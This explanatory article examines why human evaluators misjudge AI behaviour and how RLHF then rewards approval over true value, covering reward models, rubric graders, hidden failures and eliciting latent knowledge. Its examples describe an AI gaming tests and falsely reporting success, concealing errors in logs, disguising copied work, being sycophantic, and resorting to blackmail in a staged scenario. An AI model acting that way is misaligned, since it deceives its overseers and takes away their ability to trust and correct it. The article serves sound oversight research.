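# Why people struggle to judge AI behaviour, and what this does to training from human feedback

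## How human judgements train AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of the kind they preferred. Developers use RLHF when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question, but many people can recognise one. The method relies on good behaviour being easier to recognise than to specify or produce. By 2023, it had become the central method for adjusting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

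Human feedback is reliable only as far as the evaluator, the person whose judgement trains or checks the system, understands the behaviour. An evaluator who misunderstands the behaviour still gives a rating, and the algorithm uses that rating as it would a sound one.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave training from human feedback its modern form, using Atari video games and simulated robots. The system being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Software records the policy acting and shows a contractor pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractor, who has read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. A separate neural network,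 the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the training algorithm reinforces the behaviour that the reward model scores highly. These steps all run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

The method was attractive because it needed little human time. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rest. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. When the method is used with a language model, people judge answers to a prompt instead of clips, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with.

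The reward model gives each behaviour x a number r(x). A formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model turns two such numbers into a prediction of what the evaluator will choose:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

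Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each recorded choice, the algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked a and 1.31 if the evaluator picked b, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. If evaluators pick a in 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap settles near 1; if they pick it in 95 of 100, it settles near 3. The formula has no term for whether the evaluators were right, so the gap is the same whether 95 of 100 evaluators judge correctly or fall for the same trick.

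Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. This accounts for lapses of attention but not for systematic mistakes.

### True value, approval and score

Training from human feedback involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. The true value of a behaviour is how good the evaluator would judge it to be with full information, skill and time. Approval is the rating the evaluator actually gives. The reward model's score is a prediction of approval.

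Suppose a programmer asks a system to repair a program with seven faults. Version A repairs six and comes with a note that the seventh remains. Version B repairs two, switches off the tests that would have exposed the other five, and comes with a report of success. Count true value as the number of faults repaired, and let a hurried evaluator rate both versions:

| | True value | Approval | Reward model's score |
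|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 6 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Version B | 2 | 7 | 6.8 |

With a gap of 1.7, the reward model predicts that evaluators will prefer B about 85% of the time, and training moves the policy towards B. The reward model has predicted approval almost perfectly. More comparisons would bring 5.1 closer to 5 and 6.8 closer to 7, but they would not reduce the difference between B's approval of 7 and its true value of 2, because training never measures true value. Optimisation raises predicted approval, so it improves true value only as far as approval tracks it, which depends on what the evaluator understands.

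In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT‑4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone at that moment, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on such short-term feedback. The buttons were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to produce the problem.

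### Cotra's dilemma

In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators have no good simple way to handle an action they cannot follow at all. Her text was part of a call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, which abergal (2021) posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*.

If evaluators approve whatever looks fine, they still deter a model from blatant theft, but a capable enough model may learn to enter into financial contracts so intricate that nobody recognises them as theft. If they penalise everything they do not understand, the model becomes much less useful and less careful competitors overtake it. Developers could instead drop human judgement and train on an outcome that anyone can measure, such as quarterly profit. Cotra objects that the easiest way to achieve a high profit figure may be to steal, manipulate the accountants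 or capture the regulator, and that a powerful enough system might tamper with the measuring instruments.

In an invented example, a system proposes 100 contracts that its evaluators cannot understand. Ninety are honest and gain 1 unit each, while ten are disguised theft and do 20 units of harm each. Approving all of them yields 90 − 200 = −110. Rejecting all of them yields 0 and loses the 90 units of gain from the honest contracts. An evaluator who rejected eight of the ten thefts and approved everything else would get 90 − 40 = 50. The actual result of approving everything would be worse than −110, because training changes the mix of contracts by shifting the policy towards whichever ones look best.

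The dilemma holds only while the evaluators' understanding stays fixed, and Cotra wanted to improve that understanding. Her suggestions included helper models that point out flaws, and an experiment to test whether a model trained on ratings given after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought would also do well on ratings given after five hours. She also asked what happens when developers combine the two signals, for instance by rewarding a negotiating agent for the money it wins while people who cannot catch every lie rate its conduct.

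Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted somewhat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as the problem of securing good behaviour when developers have only limited access to the true objective because evaluating it takes too long. For an office-cleaning robot, the true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug.

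*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, even once they reach or exceed broadly human-level performance. At that level, a user could inspect a model's work for a week and still misjudge it. This newer definition is harder to meet than the earlier one because a bigger budget for evaluators is not enough. How soon the problem becomes pressing depends on the task. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thought that people rating chatbot answers at the time could usually tell what was going on, and expected this to end.

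### Tests, rubrics and AI graders

Developers in 2025 and 2026 still have people compare pairs of answers, but no longer rely on this method. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, without identifying whose preferences they are. For the Claude 4 models of 2025, the vast majority of the alignment training was still ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Those conversations contained no use of tools, and the training did not carry over well to agents, systems that act through software. In a staged scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic attributes this mostly to tendencies that the model had before this training and that chat ratings failed to remove, and much less to mistaken rewards. So the main problem was that the ratings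 did not cover what the model did as an agent.

The simplest substitute for a rating is an automatic test. Software compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against a set of checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this requires a right answer to check against. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) stresses that a reward for the correct final answer gives no information about the reasoning that led to it. A wrong argument that reaches the right number therefore earns full marks. Leike also remarked that there are some questions he would not want to answer by running a test, such as whether an agent's actions would injure somebody.

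For open-ended work, developers write rules. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from the model. People judge the principles in the document, and Claude uses them to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on those rankings.

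A rubric is a narrower kind of rule, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model mark answers against such lists and used the marks as the reward. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, their best variant beat a model trained on an AI judge's direct overall ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. The usual reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for both naming a drug interaction and telling the patient to call a doctor, and 2 for not recommending a needless scan. An answer that does everything except tell the patient to call a doctor earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, but a lenient grader that credits the half-met criterion in full would give it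 1.0.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that slip more often than any other. The researchers trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weaker AI grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three frontier models re-mark the answers. Before training, 19.8% of the weaker grader's verdicts in science credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected, against 5.5% for the stronger grader. Training with the weaker grader made this worse. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

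However, a better grader did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that rated the answers without it preferred the model from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These judges are also AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. They justify using it on the grounds that it agrees with human graders about as much as human graders agree with one another, so the evaluation still depends on human judgement.

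Another option is to have AI graders check each other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that puts several AI graders inside the training loop and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal. This can help when only one grader errs. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the different types of failure occurred in nearly the same proportions for the weak and strong graders, which suggests that graders share many of their blind spots. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) also raises the concern that a poorly aligned grader may have hidden biases, or that a more capable model may exploit it.

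Graders can also be given the wrong text to score. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that in some training runs for recent models, OpenAI unintentionally let AI graders score the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

People still have to decide whether a rubric leaves out accuracy, whether to trust a grader's verdicts and whether a test covers the faults that matter. They make fewer of these judgements than they made ratings, but each one affects more answers, because a gap in a grader's instructions affects every answer it marks. Before release, OpenAI has its own experts spend time with a new model to catch what automated evaluations miss, a step the company calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of these testers reported doubts about the model's behaviour before the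 sycophantic update, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

### Where understanding fails

The clip, answer or report that evaluators see may leave out something that determines whether the behaviour was good, a problem researchers call partial observability. For example, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object. Evaluators may also see everything but not know enough to judge it. Someone who reads only English, for instance, cannot rate a translation into Thai. Or they may have both the evidence and the knowledge but lack the time to put them together, which is common among evaluators paid a fixed sum per example.

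Casper and colleagues class missing information and haste as tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could reduce. They class the inability to judge hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. Evaluators who lack information need a fuller record, those who can't judge the task, such as a translation, need expertise, and those in a hurry need more time or less material. In practice, these problems overlap. A hurried evaluator who reads only the last page of a two-hundred-page record gives the reward model the same information as one who never received the other pages.

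## When the evaluator cannot see what happened

In an early and much-cited failure of the method of Christiano and colleagues, evaluators used video to judge a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers then added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

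These evaluators knew what a grasp looks like, and the clips were short enough to watch properly. But they could not judge depth from the video, so a hundred more evaluators watching it would probably have made the same mistake. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers could tell that depth information was missing.

AI behaviour is harder to judge when the system works out of sight. By 2023, ChatGPT could read web pages that its users never saw, and the users still rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software agents run commands in the background and return the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) expected that evaluators of such systems would by default see only part of what happened, and worked out mathematically what RLHF does in that case.

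### A model of the evaluator's belief

The model separates what happens from what the evaluator sees. A run of the system, s, is a sequence of states such as "driver installed" or "installation failed". Each state carries a reward, and the rewards add up to the true value of the run, G(s). The evaluator receives only an observation, o, such as a log file, and several different runs can produce the same log. From the log the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each run that might lie behind it. Approval is the average true value under that belief:

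approval(o) = sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When the evaluator compares two observations, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of choosing each one, using these averages in place of the scores. So the evaluator in the model has the right values and calculates correctly, and can be wrong only in their belief about what happened. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect real evaluators to do at least as badly.

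Standard RLHF does not model the evaluator's belief about what happened. It treats a choice between two logs as a choice between the two runs that produced them, so it favours the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator on average.

### An installation with an empty log

Suppose an agent tries to install software and succeeds in 60% of runs. A success is worth +1 and a failure −1, so the true average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If the log shows both successes and failures, average approval is also 0.2.

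Now suppose the agent redirects its error messages, so that a failed installation leaves an empty log. The evaluator thinks an empty log is 80% likely to mean success, so rates it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Average approval rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

| What a failure leaves in the log | How the evaluator reads it | Average approval | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | As a failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
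| Nothing | As a success, with probability 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | As a failure | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that left its errors in the log would need to succeed in 92% of runs to earn 0.84. Training therefore rewards redirecting the error stream as much as raising the success rate from 60% to 92%, and redirecting is presumably much easier to learn.

An evaluator who knows that empty logs mean failure brings the average back to 0.2. Lang and colleagues show that, more generally, average approval equals true value if evaluators know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about it. Such evaluators could even give correct feedback without looking at anything, by working out how well the policy does on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training keeps changing the policy, so an evaluator who was right about empty logs last week may be wrong about them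 today. In this example, the informed evaluator also only removes the gain from hiding errors. Both ways of logging now earn 0.2, so the feedback gives the agent no incentive to show errors in the logs again.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong under such feedback, both based on how far the evaluator misjudges the policy's runs. The overestimation error is the average amount by which approval exceeds true value, counting zero for runs where it does not. In the example with the empty log, it is 0.4 × (0.6 − (−1)) = 0.64. The underestimation error is the average amount by which approval falls below true value, counted the same way.

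A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than some reference policy and earns more approval than that policy does. The agent with the redirected errors fits this definition. The definition concerns only the effect on the evaluator's beliefs and does not require the system to intend anything.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value. It performs worse because it does too much to correct the evaluator's low opinion of it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets their supervisor for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. Explaining it for the full hour would leave the supervisor better informed, but there would be no time left to plan.

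Their main theorem concerns a policy that RLHF considers optimal but that is not truly optimal. Compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF passes over, it must show at least one of these failures. The reason is an identity that follows from the definitions:

average approval = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that RLHF picks has higher approval but lower true value than the policy it is compared with, so evaluators must overestimate its value more or underestimate it less. If overestimation is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because approval is also higher. Otherwise, underestimation must be lower, and the policy shows overjustification, because true value is also lower. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation.

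Making evaluators more suspicious may not stop an agent from hiding its failures. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, the agent may try to install Nvidia's CUDA software. Not trying is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −5 minus a penalty for hiding it. If the penalty is 1, a hidden failure is worth −6. An evaluator who finds nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent never tried or failed and hid it. If the evaluator believes the probability of a hidden failure is p, the expected value of the empty log is −6p. This is better than −5 whenever p is below 5/6, so hiding a failure gets the agent a better rating until the evaluator is more than 83% sure of being deceived.

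Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, and that the installation works only one time in ten. An attempt is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the agent should not try to install CUDA. But not trying produces a silent log, which this evaluator rates at −5.4. Training therefore favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because doing nothing would look like a cover-up. Whenever an attempt has some chance of success but less than one in three, standard RLHF leads to the wrong choice however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying and hiding any failure always looks better on average than not trying, because it ends either in the same silent log or in a visible success.

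In a companion example, a successful installation can leave an empty log. The agent can install NumPy, a Python library, with default settings that log only errors, or with settings that produce a long report the user would rather not see. Suppose a success is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, the long report lowers the value of a success by 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The quiet installation is then worth 2 on average, the one with the report 1.5, and skipping the job 0. If the evaluator thinks an empty log is less than 30% likely to mean success, RLHF trains the agent to install with the report. Above 30%, it trains the agent to skip the job. It never favours the quiet installation, because that might log an error, while skipping the job always leaves the log empty.

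Lang and colleagues also ran these examples as small simulations with a synthetic evaluator. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the algebra predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings tested. These results confirm the derivations but do not show how often real evaluators hold such beliefs. The model also leaves out systems that report on their own work, because observations in it depend only on the state of the environment. An AI that manages someone's savings could tell them the money is growing while it shrinks, which is a more direct way to mislead than suppressing error messages.

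### When feedback leaves the true value open

The training algorithm described so far ignores the evaluator's limited view. If developers knew the belief B exactly and built it into the algorithm, they could look for a true value function that explains the ratings, given what the evaluator believed. Sometimes only one function fits, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other cases many functions fit, and no amount of feedback of the same kind can distinguish them.

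The CUDA example is one of the ambiguous cases. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator believes that 90% of successes came from the ordinary command and 10% from the version with suppression, and values both at 10, the rating is 10. It would also be 10 if the evaluator valued ordinary successes at 0 and successes with suppression at 100, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. An algorithm that inferred the second set of values would train the agent to suppress errors every time, even though it had modelled the evaluator's belief perfectly.

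In general, adding a change to the true value function leaves the ratings the same if the change averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, and it includes only changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. In the NumPy example, the only such change is zero. Only one log there could have come from more than one sequence of events, and the ratings of the other logs determine enough of the rewards to work out the value of each of those sequences.

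Lang and colleagues tried the corrected algorithm in four settings, two from each example. Standard RLHF had learned a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. The theory had predicted leftover ambiguity in one of those three, and they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values. This matters because nobody will ever know an evaluator's beliefs exactly.

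### Modelling what evaluators believe

People don't hold a probability for every possible run of a computer system, so the belief B is hard to specify for any realistic task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces it with a model closer to how people think. In this model, an evaluator cares about a set of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and gives each one a weight. The true value of a run is found by multiplying each feature's weight by how strongly the feature is really present, then adding the results. Approval is calculated the same way, but with how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present.

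In the robot hand example, if developers knew the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they could treat the approval as approval of grasping. The policy would then receive no reward for hovering in front of the camera.

To make this correction, developers must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in any given run, and how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present after any given observation. Only the weights can be unknown at the start. Developers can infer them from the ratings, and may also use prior knowledge about which weights are plausible. These requirements are demanding, since evaluators themselves struggle to know which features are really present.

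One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns computer code with security vulnerabilities. The evaluator sees all of the code but still misses the flaw, so the approach also applies to gaps in knowledge. To use invented numbers, working code is worth +2 and a vulnerability −5. An evaluator who overlooks the vulnerability in program A rates it +2. If evaluators overlook every vulnerability, their ratings fit any weight for vulnerabilities, even a positive one, and the inferred reward might encourage them. But if the evaluator notices the vulnerability in program B, which also works, and rates it −3, subtracting the +2 for working code gives the vulnerability's weight, −5. Developers who know that program A also contains a vulnerability can then correct its rating from +2 to −3, even though the evaluator missed it.

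Lang and Forré prove that such a correction works whenever the features of every possible run can be built up, by scaling and adding, from the beliefs that the evaluator's observations produce. In practice, evaluators can often miss a kind of harm, as long as they sometimes notice it. If a trick fools every evaluator every time, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluators would have minded it.

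They also prove that the model of the evaluator need not be exact. A broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. In their example, a hand should press a button in a two-by-two grid, but the evaluator looks from below and cannot tell the rows apart. The ratings determine the true value if developers assume that only presses can earn a reward and that the orientation of the scene doesn't matter. Without the assumption about orientation, the true value remains ambiguous, because an inferred reward could favour a misplaced press in one position and penalise its mirror image by the same amount, and the evaluator would see no difference between the two presses.

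The theory gives little guidance on how to build a model of a real evaluator. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. One version of the AI model would read the full record of a run, and a second version would stand in for the evaluator. Developers would fit weights on the second version's features to match the ratings, then apply those weights to the first version's features.

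If the evaluators' only problem is missing information, the remedy is fairly simple. The reward model learns from exactly what the evaluators saw, and gets the full record only later, when it scores the policy. In the case of the installation with the empty log, the reward model might learn from visible failures that failure is bad, and then detect the hidden ones in the full record. That would work only if the evaluators had seen some failures.

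If evaluators also misunderstand what they see, the second version has to reproduce their misunderstanding. Lang and Forré propose prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They consider this the most speculative part of the plan, because a model that answers as a person would may still represent the truth internally. They ran no experiments, so the proposal relies on the proofs and on other researchers' evidence that AI models represent many human concepts in a simple enough form.

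### Consequences that have not happened yet

Advice can look good when the evaluator rates it and turn out badly a month later. The outcome has not happened yet at the time of rating, so more monitoring would not reveal it. The evaluator has to predict it, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that rating advice immediately therefore rewards a system for making people too optimistic.

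Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators an outcome before they rate. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would sometimes mean letting people come to harm, so in their method, called hindsight simulation, an AI model simulates what the user does next and what results. The simulator does not read the conversation when it works out the state of the world, so the AI being trained cannot improve the simulated result by describing a product flatteringly. For this reason, they argue that the simulator can help even if it is inaccurate.

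They tested the idea on chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot is given a table with the features and prices of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as that a television have 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot about it. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8.

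The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings, so the training used no human feedback. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. Training with hindsight raised both. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

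Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants chose which questions to ask, received answers generated in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave a regret rate.

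| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one chatbot left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. That chatbot's immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

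The training also had some effect outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

The experiment suited hindsight in one respect, because the outcome depended on a single fact that the simulator could look up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long processes with many stages. A simulator can also be consistently wrong. If it predicts that a cheap roof repair will last twenty years when it really lasts two, evaluators will see contented homeowners every time, and training will favour recommending the cheap repair. The chatbot can learn to give this advice even though it cannot cause the simulator's error.

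## When the evaluator knows less than the system

Even a complete record of what happened doesn't help evaluators who fail to notice the fact that matters. In 2016 Paul Christiano, lead author of the paper on the Atari experiments, called this the informed oversight problem. An agent, A, takes an action. An evaluator, B, scores it, and training pushes A towards whatever B scores highly. Even if B is more capable than A overall, A may base its choice on something that never occurs to B, so B's score doesn't take it into account.

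### The copied novel and the oracle

Taylor and colleagues (2016) give the example of a system that learns to write original novels. The system could copy an existing novel and disguise the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but a text search would miss the match, and the evaluator doesn't know which book to check. Even an evaluator who is a far better judge of fiction than the system could be fooled, because the system needs only one book to copy, while the evaluator has to rule out every book it could have used.

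Training can work even when the evaluator, B, gives inaccurate scores. According to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, maximising B's score for an action amounts to maximising the action's true value if the system, A, can't predict which way B will err, even using everything it knows. If B is off by two points at random, A can't deliberately choose actions that B will overrate. But A can predict that B will overrate a copied novel, so training rewards copying.

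Christiano also used a toy model that counts queries to an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed output for each input. Arbital has a similar example with a one-way function O, which is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. A's job is to output a random string of bits. A could cheat by picking a short string x and outputting O(111x), which looks just as random. If x is 40 bits long, cheating takes one query, and B would need about 1.1 trillion queries to be sure that A hadn't cheated. If B can make a million queries, a million times as many as A used, it will catch the cheat about once in 1.1 million attempts.

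If the goal is reversed, so that A should output a string that equals O(111x) for some x, B still can't recognise such a string alone, but A can reveal x and B can confirm it with a single query. A comment on the Arbital page distinguishes tasks where there is a short proof that an answer is good, which A has every reason to supply, from tasks where there is only a short proof that an answer is bad. In the second kind, the difficulty is getting A to provide evidence against itself. For example, naming the source proves that a novel is a copy, but nothing comparably short proves that a novel is original.

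B could simply reject whatever it cannot verify, but Cotra's dilemma applies here too, because B would also reject good work.

### Rewarding explanations

Christiano's suggestion was to have A submit a report along with its action. For a novel, the report might list the works that it borrows from or copies. A would then receive the reward

B + λ·Info

where B is the evaluator's score after reading the report, Info measures how much the report told the evaluator about the action, and λ sets how much information counts. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two terms conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the score. The agent may then withhold the explanation, or it may choose an action because there is a lot to explain about it.

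Here is how that could look for the novel, with invented scores:

| What A does | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original novel and lists its influences | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Copies a novel and says nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies a novel and names the source | 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 17 |

When λ is small, A copies without naming the source, because naming it lowers A's score by 8 points and earns only 0.8 for information. When λ is large, A copies a novel so that it can earn the information reward for disclosing the copying. B then knows exactly what happened, but training still favours copying.

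No value of λ works for these numbers, because the original novel beats silent copying only if λ is above 3 and beats confessed copying only if λ is below about 0.71. With other numbers, some values can work. If the original novel scored 8 and its report were worth 3, any λ between 0.33 and 1.4 would do. But to find those values, developers would have to know how many points each hidden fact would take off the score, and they don't know what the hidden facts are. They would also need a single λ that works for every task.

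Saunders proposes that B learn from each explanation and reward A only for new information. B scores each action before reading the report on it, but remembers all the earlier reports. The first time A presents a disguised copy and explains the disguise, it gets full marks for both the action and the report. The second time, B recognises the trick and A gets little for either. This works only if explanations generalise. A report helps B judge future novels if it describes the rewriting scheme, but not if it only names one stolen book. Saunders also concedes that A may learn to carry out a trick before it learns to explain it, and that nobody could detect the problem in the meantime.

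His other idea, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is to check at random and punish heavily. Suppose B compares each novel with ten random books from a library of a million. B catches a copy once in 100,000 times, so a penalty of a million points makes the expected loss 10, more than the 9 points that copying earns. This works only if the agent understands the scheme in advance, because one that learned purely by trial and error would copy about 100,000 novels, on average, before its first penalty. Saunders also notes that an agent trying to avoid accidental resemblance to a book would write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

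### Eliciting latent knowledge

Reports depend on the agent volunteering what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a way to train a model to answer truthfully when people ask. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine.

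The predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. This puts it in agent A's position and people in B's. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

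They suggest adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple situations, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, for instance, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
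- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same footage, and gives that as its answer.

If people label 1,000 easy situations correctly, both reporters score 1,000. Their answers differ only when the camera has been fooled, and the human simulator then reports that all is well. Labelling mistakes give the human simulator the higher score. If people get 20 of the 1,000 labels wrong, it copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator drops to 980.

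Christiano, Cotra and Xu left open whether training would produce a reporter that answers honestly or one that predicts the evaluator's opinion. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour cannot determine which it produces. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about those three, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't reward an answer about it for being true. A report might lead a person to conclude that the day was sunny, while the system infers from subtler patterns that it was overcast. An honest system would then answer "overcast", and one that predicts the evaluator's opinion would answer "sunny". The two always agree on temperature, rainfall and wind.

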